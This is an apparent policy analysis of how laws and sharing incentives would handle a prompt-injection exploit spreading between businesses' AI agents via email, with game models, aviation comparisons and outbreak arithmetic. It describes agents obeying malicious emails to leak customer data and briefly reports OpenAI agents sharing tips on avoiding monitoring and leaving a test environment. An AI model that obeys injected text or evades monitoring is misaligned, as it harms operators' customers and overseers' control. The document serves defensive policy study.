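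The ten firms with the browser assistant are worse off. The CRA covers a remote service when it supports a product the customer has, such as an installed program, but probably not a service that runs only in a browser. If so, the rival would have no CRA duty to report or to warn its customers. The Irish team could tell the rival what it knew, but the CRA requires national teams to share with each other, not with other manufacturers.

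If several manufacturers reported the same injection, they might do so in different countries, each describing only its own product. ENISA would normally receive all of these reports, so it is well placed to notice that they concern the same exploit. It will also add flaws to a public European database once they are fixed. There isn't much evidence yet on how well this works. The platform is less than three months old, and ENISA's first report on trends may not come out until September 2028.

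### The copied emails

The most certain reporting duty in the forty-firm case comes from the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which is not an AI law. An organisation that loses control of personal data must generally notify its data protection authority within 72 hours, unless the loss is unlikely to put anyone at risk. It must also tell the people concerned if the risk to them is high. Business email contains many names and private details, so most of the European firms would probably have to report. Unlike the duties in the AI Act and the CRA, this one falls on the operators themselves.

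A supplier that handles data on a customer's behalf must tell that customer about a breach without undue delay. This would cover the browser assistant, so its maker would have to warn customers whose data had leaked, but not those whose assistants were only vulnerable. Data protection authorities in several countries might then receive two dozen reports of leaked email by Friday, written by firms that mostly didn't know about each other. The authorities would judge whether each firm had protected its data properly, and might not notice that all the leaks had the same cause.

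### Two state laws

California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act apply to developers of "frontier models", which California defines by the amount of computation used in training. SB 53, which took effect in January 2026, requires developers to report a "critical safety incident" to California's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of discovering it. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious physical injury, they must tell an appropriate authority within 24 hours.

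SB 53's list of critical safety incidents covers catastrophes of a kind the law defines, with more than 50 deaths or serious injuries or over a billion dollars in damage. It also covers theft of a model or loss of control over one, but only if this causes death or bodily injury. The last item is a model that deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, in a way that materially increases the risk of catastrophe, unless this happens in a test designed to provoke it. The forty-firm outbreak fits none of these, so the developer would not have to report it to California. The deception item might fit OpenAI's agents better, since they swapped advice on how to avoid monitoring, but lawyers could argue about how much that had raised the risk of catastrophe.

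The Office of Emergency Services may pass reports to the governor, the legislature, other state agencies and the federal government. From 2027 it will also publish an annual summary without names. SB 53 doesn't require the office to warn operators. Members of the public can also report critical safety incidents, which is unusual among these laws, but a strange email received by a haulier wouldn't count as one.

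New York's governor signed the RAISE Act in December 2025, with agreed changes that brought it close to California's law. It is due to take effect on 1 January 2027. Developers will have 72 hours to report an incident to a new office in the state's Department of Financial Services, compared with 15 days in California. Like California's law, the act would probably not cover an outbreak in which nobody is hurt.

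### The federal rule for critical infrastructure

The Cyber Incident Reporting for Critical Infrastructure Act (CIRCIA) dates from 2022, but its main duty has not yet taken effect. Covington's *CISA Town Halls Signal Key Cyber Rule Changes Ahead* (2026) says it covers a broad range of owners and operators in 16 sectors. They would have to report a covered incident to CISA within 72 hours of reasonably believing it occurred, and a ransom payment within 24 hours.

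CISA proposed a rule in April 2024 and missed the October 2025 deadline to finish it. Mascellino (2026), in *CISA Expands Incident Reporting Form While CIRCIA Mandate Waits*, reported on 10 November that the final rule had been under White House review since 1 October and that only federal civilian agencies had to report to CISA for now. As of December, the rule still appears to be pending. Wiley's *Last Call for Public Comment on DHS Cyber Incident Reporting Rules* (2026) notes that the draft final text isn't public, so outsiders can't tell how much CISA has changed which firms or incidents the rule covers.

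The hospital group therefore does not currently have to report to CISA. It might have had to under the 2024 proposal, which covered unauthorised access to a firm's private information through a compromised cloud provider or supplier. Lawyers would again have to settle whether an assistant that has obeyed a malicious email is "compromised" in this sense.

CIRCIA has stronger provisions than the AI laws for sharing the information in reports. It requires CISA to review each report immediately and, if it relates to a continuing threat, to send anonymised warning signs and defensive measures rapidly to those who need them. CISA's Chris Butera made the same case for voluntary reports in November, when the agency introduced a new form, saying that "one organization's detection is another's protection". The form should help CISA connect incidents that would otherwise look separate, but its questions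 about attacks use the terms of ATT&CK, MITRE's catalogue for attacks on ordinary computer systems, rather than ATLAS, its catalogue for AI. A prompt injection that spread by email might therefore be counted as phishing.

The 2015 law that protects voluntary sharing is separate from CIRCIA. Geller (2026) reports in *AI threats create ‘urgent’ need to renew cybersecurity information-sharing law* that industry associations want Congress to renew the 2015 law for another ten years.

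### Where the reports go

| Law | Position in December 2026 | Who reports to whom | Time limit | Who else must hear | The forty-firm case |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI Act, Article 73 | Almost nothing to apply to before December 2027 | Makers of high-risk systems to a national regulator or the AI Office | 15 days, or 2 or 10 for some cases | The Commission | No report |
| AI Act, Article 55, with the Code | In force | Makers of the largest models to the AI Office | 2 to 15 days under the Code | National authorities, where appropriate | Perhaps, from the model's developer |
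| Cyber Resilience Act | In force since September | Manufacturers to a national response team and ENISA | 24 hours, then 72 hours | Other national teams and affected users | Yes, from the Dublin company |
| GDPR | In force | Organisations holding personal data to their data protection authority | 72 hours | People at high risk, and customers of a supplier with a breach | Yes, from most of the EU firms |
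| SB 53 | In force | Developers of frontier models to California's Office of Emergency Services | 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are at risk | Nobody | No report |
| RAISE Act | Starts in January 2027 | Developers of frontier models to a New York state office | 72 hours | No duty to warn operators | No report |
| CIRCIA | Final rule pending | Critical infrastructure firms to CISA | 72 hours, or 24 for a ransom payment | Those who need the warning, without the victim's name | No report yet |

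Under the laws written for AI, reports go to an authority and mostly stay there. The two cybersecurity laws, the CRA and CIRCIA, also require reports, but the recipient must pass information on, much as a CERT would. Adapting those two laws would therefore be a better way to help operators warn each other than adding another duty to the AI Act.

Most of these duties fall on the companies that make models and products, although an operator may well be the first to notice a problem. Article 26 of the AI Act will require firms that use a high-risk system to tell its provider immediately about a serious incident, but the Omnibus postponed this requirement as well.

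None of these laws would have made firm A, the freight broker, warn firm C. If A were in the EU, it would probably have to report the theft of its customer list to its data protection authority once it noticed. C would hear from its software's manufacturer only if C used an affected product. B has no duty to report its blocked email, though ENISA plans to let anyone report near misses through the CRA platform in a later phase. B could then send the email to a national response team, which could warn other hauliers but would not have to.

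## Why would a firm keep an exploit to itself, and what has changed that in other fields?

No law requires firm B to report its blocked email, so an exchange for agent exploits would depend largely on what firms choose to share. Gailmard, Spence and colleagues (2025), who propose a US system for reporting harmful events that involve AI in *Known Unknowns and Unknown Unknowns*, expect companies to withhold information for fear of lawsuits, regulatory scrutiny, and damage to their reputation and competitive position. Competition law, promises to customers and the temptation to let others do the reporting also discourage sharing. Other fields have partly solved most of these problems.

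### Lawsuits and regulators

Once firm A has written down how its agent sent out the customer list, the customers' lawyers can ask a court for the document. Capital One, an American bank, faced a similar demand after it lost data on about 100 million people in 2019. It hired the security firm Mandiant to investigate, then tried to keep Mandiant's report out of the lawsuits that followed. In 2020 a federal court ordered the bank to hand over the report, partly because it had already given it to four regulators and its accountants.

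Lawyers often respond to this risk by directing the breach investigation and telling the technical investigators to leave out recommendations, or not to write a final report at all. Schwarcz, Wolff and Woods found this through more than sixty interviews with people who deal with breaches, reported in *How Privilege Undermines Cybersecurity* (2023). A firm whose lawyers do this has little to send a response team, even if its engineers would like to help.

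There is less evidence about AI specifically, and most of it is opinion. Several experts consulted for GAO's *AI and Cybersecurity* (2026) named insufficient data sharing as a key challenge. Bureaucracy Times' *Congress Has Let the Government's Cyber Info-Sharing Law Lapse Twice* (2026) reports that GAO's experts consider uncertainty about liability a major reason firms are reluctant to share what they know about AI tools. That fits reports, which OpenAI denies, that legal advisers resisted a wider investigation of the German wiki incident.

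Silence also carries legal risk. In 2022 a jury convicted Uber's former security chief, Joe Sullivan, of obstructing a federal investigation and concealing a crime. He had hidden a 2016 breach from a regulator that was already investigating the company. But few firms that block an odd email are under investigation at the time, so the case gives B little reason to report it.

### Reputation and customers' secrets

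Cavusoglu, Mishra and Raghunathan (2004) found that companies lost about 2.1 percent of their market value, on average, within two days of announcing a breach. Campbell, Gordon, Loeb and Zhou (2003) found a significant drop only when the breach exposed confidential data. Both studies are old and cover only listed companies, but if the pattern still holds, A has much more to lose than B, whose near miss exposed nothing.

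The usual remedy is anonymity. In a commentary for SC Media, the founders of AIUC, a company that insures AI agents, suggest that firms describe what the agent did and which safeguards failed without naming themselves. This works less well for an exploit that spreads between firms. If firm B receives the exploit in a message from firm A, B can withhold its own name, but a useful report has to tell the response team that the message came from A. The team therefore has to protect A as well as B, or firms will hesitate to report their business partners.

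AIUC's founders also want insurers to pool what they learn from claims, as some cyber insurers already do. AIUC would benefit from this. A firm that wants its insurer to pay has to explain what went wrong, so insurers may learn of incidents that nobody else hears about. A claim may arrive weeks after the attack, but insurers could at least notice that several customers had the same problem.

A's contracts may forbid it to share some of the evidence with outsiders, because its logs contain other companies' emails. A can often start by sending the response team only the malicious passage, which can usually be separated from the business correspondence around it. Operators could also add a clause to their standard contracts permitting them to send malicious content to a response team. EU data protection law already recognises network security as a legitimate reason for processing personal data,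 as long as the firm uses only what is strictly necessary.

### Competitors and competition law

A developer that reports an exploit helps its rivals fix their products and may give them a selling point against it. In *The Economic Incentives for Sharing Security Information* (2005), Gal-Or and Ghose modelled two firms that compete on price and decide how much to spend on security and how much security information to share. In the model, firms gain more from sharing when competition is fiercer, because better security attracts customers and reduces the need to cut prices. When one firm shares or invests more, the other has reason to do so too. Larger firms also benefit more from sharing.

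The large AI developers sell similar products, so by this reasoning they should be keen to share. The Frontier Model Forum agreement fits this, but Longpre and colleagues did not find much sharing between developers. The model may underweight the embarrassment of telling a rival about one's own failure. It also suggests that the small operators in the freight case have less to gain, which is a problem for an exchange that needs their reports.

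Companies may also worry that regular meetings between rivals will look like a cartel. In 2014 the US Justice Department and the Federal Trade Commission, which enforce competition law, said that properly designed sharing of cyber threat information was unlikely to raise concerns. They said technical data about an attack is very different from prices or business plans. Meserole's request for clearer guidance still makes sense if developers want to act together as well as exchange data. Six companies would need better legal protection to agree to block the same small firm's agent than to exchange the text of an injection.

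### Free riding

A firm that reads everyone else's warnings and never writes one gets most of the benefit at almost no cost. In *Sharing Information on Computer Systems Security*, Gordon, Loeb and Lucyshyn (2003) show that when firms share, each can reach its previous level of security for less money, so all of them are better off. But each firm then gains even more by breaking the agreement and relying on what the others spend. If they all do this, the sharing stops and the firms spend too little on security. Even when sharing lasts, every firm cuts its own spending, so security improves overall only if the shared information more than makes up for the cuts. Gordon, Loeb and Lucyshyn conclude that sharing needs some added incentive.

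ISACs keep their members' exchanges confidential, so little public data exists on how much each member contributes. More is known about Automated Indicator Sharing, a free US government service that sends technical signs of attacks straight to participants' computers. Participants can send information back, but the Congressional Research Service's *The Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015* (2026) says the service mainly distributes information from government agencies. In 2018, Nextgov reported that only six organisations outside the federal government were contributing. The Department of Homeland Security's inspector general later found that the volume shared fell by 93 percent between 2020 and 2022, and that over half the participants left. Much of the fall in volume came from one federal agency that stopped contributing, so free riding doesn't explain all of it.

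Goodwill alone doesn't guarantee new information either. *Helping Hands* (Bouwman et al., 2022) studied a volunteer group of more than 4,000 people who shared threat data during the COVID-19 pandemic. The group's list of dangerous web addresses came mostly from sources the security industry already had. The group was more useful on pandemic-related threats, its original subject, because existing defences covered only about a quarter of those addresses when the group listed them. This is mildly encouraging for an exchange that specialises in agent exploits, as long as it keeps to that subject.

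### A game with two firms

A small model makes it easier to see what would keep firms sharing. Suppose two firms each discover one exploit a month. Reporting it costs the sharer an amount c, in staff time, legal risk and embarrassment, and gives the other firm a benefit b. With b = 5 and c = 2, the first firm's results for the month are:

| | Other firm shares | Other firm hides |
|---|---|---|
| First firm shares | 5 − 2 = 3 | −2 |
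| First firm hides | 5 | 0 |

Each firm is better off by 2 if it hides the exploit, whatever the other firm does. In a single round, then, neither shares if c is above zero, although each would get 3 instead of 0 if both shared.

Now suppose the firms meet every month, and a firm that hides an exploit gets no more reports from the other. Let w be the weight a firm gives to next month's result compared with this month's, from 0 if it ignores the future to almost 1 if it cares about both nearly equally. Sharing every month is worth

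(b − c) + w(b − c) + w²(b − c) + … = (b − c)/(1 − w).

A firm that hides an exploit gets b once and nothing afterwards. Sharing can therefore last if (b − c)/(1 − w) is at least b, which simplifies to w ≥ c/b. In the example, the weight w has to be at least 2/5.

If the fear of lawsuits raises c to 6, firms would have to give the future a weight of 1.2, which is impossible because the weight can't exceed 1. Each firm would lose 1 a month even when both share, so the threat of exclusion would give neither a reason to share. A safe harbour that lowered c to 3 would make sharing possible again for firms that give the future a weight of at least 0.6.

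A larger group can have a similar effect, because one report may help many firms and costs little more to send to all of them. With three members, each report still costs 6 but benefits two others, and each member receives two reports. The required weight is then 6/10, or 0.6, without any legal change. This is a good reason to send reports through an exchange instead of having each firm warn its partners separately.

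However, the calculation assumes that everyone can tell when a firm has hidden something, and usually they can't. If hiding is discovered with probability p, the condition becomes w ≥ c/(c + p(b − c)). With b = 5, c = 2 and a one-in-four chance of discovery, the required weight rises from 0.4 to about 0.73. A spreading exploit may make discovery more likely, since C's inbox can show that A's agent was infected. But A may not have known, so an exchange that punished every unreported infection would also punish firms that were unaware of theirs.

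The model also treats the firms as equals. A developer might see hundreds of exploits in a year and a haulier one in five years, so the haulier has little to offer and would wait a long time for its reward. The model also omits the benefit a firm gets from its own warning. If A helps B and C clean up, their agents won't reinfect A's, which offsets some of what A loses by sharing and might even leave it better off.

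Excluding firms that hide exploits also risks reinfection, because without warnings their agents stay vulnerable and could infect everyone else's. It would be safer to keep sending urgent warnings to every firm and withhold other benefits, such as detailed analysis, from those that don't contribute. The Cyber Threat Alliance, a group of security companies, requires its members to contribute a minimum amount of threat data. That suits companies that collect such data every day, but a 30-person freight firm couldn't meet the quota.

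### How aviation got pilots to report

On 1 December 1974, a TWA airliner approaching Washington's Dulles airport hit a mountain in Virginia, killing all 92 people on board. Six weeks earlier, a United Airlines crew had narrowly missed the same mountain after a similar misunderstanding about when to descend. United had warned its own pilots, but there was no system for warning pilots at other airlines. B and C are in much the same position as those other airlines.

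The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) started a reporting programme the following year. Pilots were reluctant to confess mistakes to the agency that could suspend their licences, so in 1976 NASA, which has no power to punish pilots, took over collecting the reports. NASA still runs the Aviation Safety Reporting System.

A pilot, controller or mechanic sends NASA an account of what happened. At least two analysts read it and can phone the reporter with questions. NASA then returns the strip of the form with the reporter's name, which serves as a dated receipt, and stores the account for study without identifying details. If the account describes a continuing hazard, NASA can quickly alert the FAA or whoever else can remove it.

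Under this immunity, the FAA can still find that a pilot broke a rule, but it waives the fine or suspension if the pilot reported to NASA within ten days. The waiver applies only if the violation was inadvertent and involved no accident or crime, and if the FAA hadn't found the pilot guilty of another violation in the previous five years. It covers only the FAA's own penalties and doesn't stop an injured passenger from suing, although Gailmard and colleagues list protection from civil liability among the system's features.

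NASA now receives about 100,000 aviation safety reports a year and says it has never revealed a reporter's identity. The volume of reports is good evidence that people trust the system. It's harder to show how many crashes the system has prevented, because aircraft, training and air traffic control improved over the same decades. Gailmard and colleagues credit it with a significant improvement in safety culture, but their source is a report by Linda Connell, who ran the system at NASA.

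The EU's Regulation 376/2014 requires people in aviation to report certain dangerous events, normally within 72 hours, and encourages them to report other events voluntarily. It forbids employers to punish staff for what they report and generally stops governments from prosecuting unintentional violations that they know about only because of a report. It doesn't protect wilful misconduct or serious disregard of an obvious risk. Criminal law can still apply, so the protection depends partly on national prosecutors.

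Both aviation systems mainly protect individuals, whereas the proposals for AI mostly concern companies. Protecting individuals could be just as useful for reporting agent incidents. An engineer who notices that an agent has been writing to strangers may want to report it while the company's lawyers are still deciding what to do. An exchange modelled on NASA's would accept a confidential report from that engineer. The engineer would also need legal protection from the employer, because a confidentiality agreement might otherwise prevent the report or lead to the engineer being fired.

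### The American law on sharing

In the United States, the Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015 lets companies share signs of a cyberattack, and ways to defend against it, with each other and with the government. According to the Congressional Research Service, the Act protects companies from lawsuits and antitrust liability for sharing this information, and exempts the information from federal and state disclosure requirements. Companies must remove personal information before sharing, and recent inspector general reviews found no case in which anyone had shared personal information in violation of the Act.

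According to CNAS (2026), a Washington think tank, regulators can't use the shared information against a company in proceedings. CNAS says the protection is strongest for reports made through designated channels at the Department of Homeland Security, where it covers lawsuits arising "from the act of sharing itself". If A reported the exploit, its customers couldn't sue it for reporting, but they could still sue over the loss of their data and demand A's own logs, which existed before the report.

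This division is sensible because A still has a reason to secure the agent. Reporting the leak doesn't excuse it, and the Act mainly removes the extra risk of telling someone. That extra risk may be most of c for a firm that expects the leak to become public anyway. But if nobody would otherwise find out, reporting can still expose the firm to every claim that follows, and the Act doesn't help much.

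### Is a prompt injection a cyber threat indicator?

The text that B blocked would be protected only if it counted as a "cyber threat indicator". The Act's definition includes methods of exploiting a security vulnerability, which the Act defines broadly as any attribute of hardware, software, a process or a procedure that could help defeat a security control. That seems to cover B's text. Another item in the definition covers tricking a legitimate user into unknowingly helping an attacker. Congress presumably had phishing in mind, and a court might have to decide whether an agent counts as a "user", but B could rely on the broader items instead.

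Reports about AI models are less certain to qualify. The Act excludes actions that solely violate a consumer product's terms of service, which might rule out a jailbreak that only makes a chatbot say something forbidden. An account of why OpenAI's agents left their test environment would also be hard to describe as an indicator, though the addresses and methods they used probably qualify. Investigators often need details of training, supervision and staff decisions, which the Act wasn't designed for.

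The Congressional Research Service notes that the Act doesn't specifically address AI. In Roll Call's *Cyber information-sharing law stuck in Senate stalemate* (2026), Michael Daniel, who leads the Cyber Threat Alliance, said one could make a good argument that the existing definitions cover much of what AI requires. He would still like Congress to add newer problems such as distillation attacks, in which someone copies a model's abilities by training another model on its answers. A company's lawyer may want more certainty before approving a report, so adding a sentence to the Act that names prompt injections and compromised agents would be worthwhile.

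### A promise with an expiry date

Congress gave the Act a ten-year term, which ended on 30 September 2025. The law firm Mayer Brown (2025) warned that losing the Act's protections could discourage sharing. According to Bureaucracy Times, Congress restored them on 12 November, let them lapse again from 31 January to 3 February 2026, and has since extended them for short periods. EconoTimes' *AI Task Force Weighs Reporting as 2015 Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act Nears* (2026) gives the current expiry date as 11 December 2026. Matishak (2026) reports in *Major cyber info-sharing law would get a brief reprieve under House spending* that a spending bill introduced in the House on 8 December would extend the Act to 19 March 2027.

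Senator Rand Paul, who chairs the responsible committee, has blocked a long renewal over an issue that has little to do with cybersecurity. He wants the renewal to include limits on officials who press social media companies to restrict speech. Thirty-five industry groups have asked Congress to extend the liability protections (DiMolfetta, 2026, *Companies warn cyber threat sharing could suffer without new legal protections*). They want the annual defence bill to keep a House provision that extends the Act to 2035.

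The lapses give some idea of how much the protections matter. Daniel told Roll Call in October that he hadn't seen "too much change" in sharing without a long-term extension. He thought the uncertainty might have discouraged new organisations from starting to share or sharing more. Established members may have kept sharing because they trusted each other or expected Congress to restore the protections soon. An exchange for agent exploits would consist mostly of newcomers, so the uncertainty would probably hurt it more than it has hurt his organisation.

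Companies have also lost protection in their meetings with the government. In March 2025 the Department of Homeland Security closed an advisory council in which companies that run essential services could discuss threats with officials in private. Its successor, ANCHOR-CI, doesn't offer the same liability protection.

The White House has tried to reduce the legal risk without waiting for Congress. On 12 November, President Trump's AI task force discussed how operators of critical infrastructure could disclose attacks without fear of legal consequences, according to EconoTimes, citing Reuters. *White House pushes regulators to boost voluntary cybersecurity information sharing* (Geller, 2026) reports that on 7 December the White House told regulators to review their policies immediately and encourage voluntary sharing with the government and within industry. Agencies have a year to act, according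 to *President Donald Trump memo gives agencies 12 months to boost cyber threat* (Stan, 2026).

The Korean outlet iNews24, citing Bloomberg, describes the memo as an attempt to extend the 2015 Act's protection. It would also cover reports of incidents that companies have no legal duty to disclose, which could include B's blocked email. Companies would still be responsible for cleaning up and preventing a repeat. The memo could reassure a firm that fears federal regulators. But a president can't stop customers from suing or states from enforcing their own laws, so Congress would have to deal with those risks.

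Under the EU's Cyber Resilience Act, reporting doesn't in itself increase a company's liability, even when the report is voluntary. As in the US, the company remains liable for the underlying failure.

### What a safe harbour would add to SAFE

SAFE has no safe harbour, and TinyFish quotes the draft as saying that "regulators and affected parties retain their legal rights". The records that members preserve for the exchange could therefore become evidence against them. According to Axios, the draft also invites government agencies to take part as "non-controlling observers". A company that has just lost its customers' data will want to know whether those agencies can open an investigation.

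The alliance relies on the security industry's habit of sharing threat intelligence. "They want to share," Nvidia's Julien Soriano told Axios about the companies interested in joining. He has a point. The first CERT had no formal immunity to offer, several security firms published their findings on ClawHub within days, and Daniel's group continued through the lapses in the 2015 Act. But security firms mostly publish incidents that happened to other organizations, which brings them customers. SAFE would ask Nvidia or Cisco to describe its own agent breaking into somebody else's system, a disclosure with a much higher c.

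SAFE's American members would have some protection anyway, because the 2015 Act, while it is in force, should cover the attack patterns and defensive measures they exchange, as long as they follow its rules. It probably wouldn't cover a full account of what went wrong inside the company, or the factual report that SAFE wants members to publish within 30 days. The exchange could therefore ask for the protected technical details first and the account of causes later.

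Gailmard and colleagues compared 11 reporting systems, mostly American. Six of them show how much legal protection can vary:

| System | Who reports | Legal protection for reporters |
|---|---|---|
| FDA database of drug side effects | Manufacturers must, doctors and patients may | For voluntary reports by health professionals |
| Vaccine side effects (VAERS) | Mostly voluntary | For manufacturers and health professionals |
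| Aviation Safety Reporting System | Voluntary | From FAA penalties, and from civil liability by their account |
| CERT/CC | Voluntary | None |
| California data breach reports | Compulsory | None |
| AI Incident Database | Voluntary | No formal protection |

CERT/CC has worked for decades without legal protection, probably because many of its reports come from people who found a flaw in someone else's product. B is more like those people than like Capital One. Firms that resist a spreading exploit are likely to report it first, so an exchange could send many of its early warnings without any new law. It would need a safe harbour mainly to get logs and explanations from firms like A.

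Gailmard and colleagues recommend protection from punitive enforcement for companies that report promptly and openly, unless they were guilty of wilful negligence or misconduct. They also suggest giving companies something in return, such as technical help or figures that let them compare themselves with their industry. The main AI developers would have to report, at first only on a narrow set of severe events, while operators and users could report voluntarily. They include compulsory reporting because voluntary systems can still miss many events even when the law protects reporters. The reports also can't show how common a failure is unless somebody knows how often people use the system.

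Critics of immunity worry that it protects negligence. Suppose A's staff approved every outgoing email without reading it, and the agent sent the customer list to a thief. If a prompt report cancelled A's liability, the customers would bear the loss and A would have less reason to be careful next time. An exception for wilful negligence wouldn't help the customers much, because A was careless rather than wilful. A company could also file a report mainly to protect itself, once it realised that someone was about to sue.

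American vaccine law shields manufacturers from many lawsuits, but a tax on each dose pays for a fund that compensates people injured by vaccines. A similar fund for AI agents would be difficult to set up because it's hard to predict the losses or decide who should pay. A simpler rule would bar courts and regulators from using an incident report as evidence but let them use the original logs and punish the underlying failure. The reporting firm's customers would then be no worse off than if the firm had said nothing.

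That rule could also encourage faster reporting. Pilots have ten days to report to NASA, which would be far too long during an outbreak. A safe harbour for agent exploits could require a first report within 24 hours of discovery, even if it contained only the malicious message and a phone number. Later additions could be protected on the same terms. A would still have to discover the leak, but its lawyers would have a reason to let the engineers report it that day.

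## Can a warning arrive in time, and what would its recipients do?

Nobody has measured how fast an exploit would spread between operators, but some simple arithmetic illustrates what a day's delay in reporting could cost.

### Twenty generations

Suppose each compromised agent passes the exploit to two others, so the number of newly compromised agents doubles with each generation. Starting from one agent, the tenth generation has 1,024 and the 20th has about a million. Reaching the 20th generation takes 20 hours if agents act every hour, or 20 days if a person has to approve each outgoing message and does so once a day. The wait for approval would slow the exploit even if staff approved every message without reading it.

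SAFE's draft gives members four business days to send a first confidential report. In the hourly outbreak, the exploit would probably have run out of agents to infect long before that deadline. In the daily outbreak, 100 compromised agents at discovery would become 1,600 by the deadline, or 6,400 if a weekend fell in between. A response team could call that many firms with help from the firms' suppliers.

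Discovery takes time too. *M-Trends 2026* (Kutscher, 2026) summarises a year of break-ins investigated by Google's security firm Mandiant. Attackers had been inside for a median of 14 days before anyone noticed, long enough for one compromised agent to become 16,384 in the outbreak that doubles daily. Victims found the first evidence themselves in only 52 percent of cases and learned of the rest from someone else.

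### How many agents need protection?

A warning doesn't have to protect every agent to stop an outbreak. Let R be the average number of further agents that each compromised agent infects when none of them has any protection. If a share p of agents becomes immune, each compromised agent infects only R(1 − p) others. The outbreak shrinks once this number falls below 1, which happens when

p > 1 − 1/R.

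For R = 2, protecting just over half of the agents is enough. For R = 4 it takes three quarters, and for R = 10 it takes 90 percent.

Protecting fewer agents than the threshold requires still slows an exploit. With R = 4, an exploit reaches a million agents in ten generations. Protecting half of the agents lowers R to 2, and the exploit then needs 20 generations. In the outbreak with hourly generations, that gives defenders ten more hours.

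An outbreak continues for a while after R falls below 1. If 1,000 agents carry the exploit and R drops to 0.5, they infect 500 more, which infect 250, and so on, for another 1,000 in total. If R only drops to 0.9, the total is another 9,000. Imperfect protection also has to reach more agents. A filter that blocks 80 percent of attempts would have to cover nearly 94 percent of agents to stop an exploit with R = 4.

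The formula assumes that any agent is equally likely to contact any other, but some businesses have far more contacts than others. A freight broker may write to hundreds of hauliers, while most hauliers deal with a few brokers. An exploit that reaches a broker can therefore spread very quickly, but protecting the brokers first could stop it while protecting far fewer agents than the formula requires.

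Unprotected agents also tend to be connected to each other. Customers of the same product get a fix together or not at all, so an exploit could keep circulating in one part of the freight trade even if three quarters of all agents were immune. However, firms mostly write to the same partners, so many of the exploit's messages would go to agents that already carry it, and growth would slow earlier than the doubling suggests.

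### The Slammer worm

The Slammer worm, also called Sapphire, began spreading through a flaw in Microsoft's database software at about 05:30 UTC on Saturday 25 January 2003. It was the fastest outbreak on record at the time. Moore, Paxson and colleagues (2003), in *The Spread of the Sapphire/Slammer Worm*, estimate that it doubled every 8.5 seconds at first and infected over 90 percent of vulnerable machines within ten minutes. It reached at least 75,000 machines, and the overload on networks led to cancelled flights and cash machine failures. At its initial pace, 20 doublings would take less than three minutes, compared with about 12 hours for Code Red, a 2001 worm that doubled about every 37 minutes.

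Slammer spread so fast because the whole worm fitted into a single 404-byte packet, which an infected machine could send to random addresses without waiting for a reply. An agent has to read one message and write another, and it usually writes to people its operator knows, so an exploit that spreads between agents is unlikely to spread as fast as Slammer. It could spread as fast as Code Red if the agents answer email as it arrives.

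Many sites began to block Slammer's traffic within an hour, but by then it had infected almost every machine it could. Moore and colleagues conclude that defences against worms this fast have to be automatic. Slammer was also unusually easy to block, because it used a network port that few sites needed for anything important. If it had used a common service, they note, blocking that service might have done more harm than the worm. An agent exploit that travels by email would present the same problem.

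Slammer was at least easy to notice. Moore and colleagues point out that if it had stopped after ten minutes, investigators might have needed hours or days to identify the attack, and might never have found many of the infected machines. Microsoft had released a patch six months earlier, but the owners of those 75,000 machines had not installed it.

### How quickly do attackers and defenders move now?

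Recent measurements of how soon attackers use a software flaw seem to contradict each other. *State of Exploitation 1H-2026* (Garrity, 2026) analysed 495 flaws that the security firm VulnCheck added to its list of exploited flaws in the first half of 2026. The median time from publication to the first known attack was 80 days, down from 120 in 2025. Kutscher puts the mean time to exploitation in 2025 at minus seven days, meaning attacks began, on average, a week before the patch came out. Help Net Security's *Attackers are handing off access in 22 seconds, Mandiant finds* reports that the same measure was 63 days in 2018.

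The two figures cover different sets of flaws and measure time from different events, and a few very early attacks can pull a mean far below the median. Garrity's data also include many early attacks, with evidence that 23 percent of the flaws were exploited on or before the day of publication. Roughly, attackers use a large minority of these flaws before any public warning, but defenders have weeks or months to deal with many of the others.

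Some attacks fall in between, and for these a day or two matters. WordPress, the website software, released a security fix on 17 July 2026. According to ELLIO's *wp2shell in the wild under 48 hours from patch to mass exploitation*, the first probe came the next morning and mass exploitation began about 16 hours later. *The Exploit Was the Bottleneck* (Ezra and Zhang, 2026) relays the security firm GreyNoise's account of an attacker who used a few hundred AI agents to attack print-management servers through two flaws published four days earlier. The agents went from an empty workspace to their first break-in in under four hours. The next morning they got into 11 organisations in 26 seconds, and the final count was 395. The agents worked through a list of targets rather than spreading from victim to victim, but a response team would have had equally little time.

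Official warnings are getting faster but still take days. Rapid7's *2026 Global Threat Landscape Report key takeaways* (2026) reports that the median time from a flaw's publication to its appearance on CISA's list of exploited flaws fell from 8.5 days to 5.0 in 2025. The mean was 28.5 days. Some earlier steps are getting slower. Nick Craig-Wood, who maintains the file-copying program rclone, says that GitHub used to assign a CVE identifier within two or three days and now takes three to four weeks (quoted in Willison, 2026). The finders of one of October's PHP flaws reported it on 24 August, and the project acknowledged the report on 21 September, according to a timeline that Willison reproduces.

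Installing the fix takes longest. *Inside the 2026 Verizon DBIR* (Abbasi, 2026) uses more than a billion records from the security company Qualys to track each copy of a flaw on each machine after CISA lists the flaw as exploited. In 2025, 35 percent of these copies were still open after 28 days, up from 27 percent the year before, and about 9 percent had no prospect of a fix soon. CyberScoop reports that Verizon found a median of 43 days for an organisation to patch a flaw fully. *Exploited Flaws Typically Take Three Months to Patch, Moody's Finds* (Poireault, 2026) reports a median of 87 days for flaws that attackers are known to use.

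If agents got fixes at the pace in the Qualys data, 65 percent would be protected after four weeks. That would stop an exploit with R = 2 but not one with R = 4, and either would have had four weeks to spread. More effort may not help much. Organisations closed more flaws in 2025 than in any earlier year, but they also had far more to close. Verizon suggests that these figures may reflect an upper limit, a "speed of light", for any process in which people have to rank problems, approve changes and wait for a maintenance slot. Qualys has an interest in this conclusion because it sells tools to automate that work, but the Slammer analysis, which was not tied to a product, reached a similar one.

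### Who can act on an alert?

A response team would therefore do best to start with the companies that can protect many agents at once. The times below are rough estimates for a team that already has the right contacts.

| Who acts | Action | Time needed | Could software do it alone? | What it leaves exposed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model developer | Filters the text on its servers | Hours | Yes, for close copies | Reworded versions and other developers' models |
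| Model developer | Retrains the model | Weeks or more | No | Downloaded copies of the old model |
| Maker of agent software | Changes a setting or ships an update | Hours if it hosts the product, otherwise days to months | Delivery, but not writing the fix | Customers who have turned updates off |
| Marketplace | Removes a skill | Minutes to hours | Yes, with a review afterwards | Copies that operators have installed |
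| Operator | Cuts off a tool or pauses the agent | Minutes, once someone reads the alert | Yes | Messages the agent has already sent |

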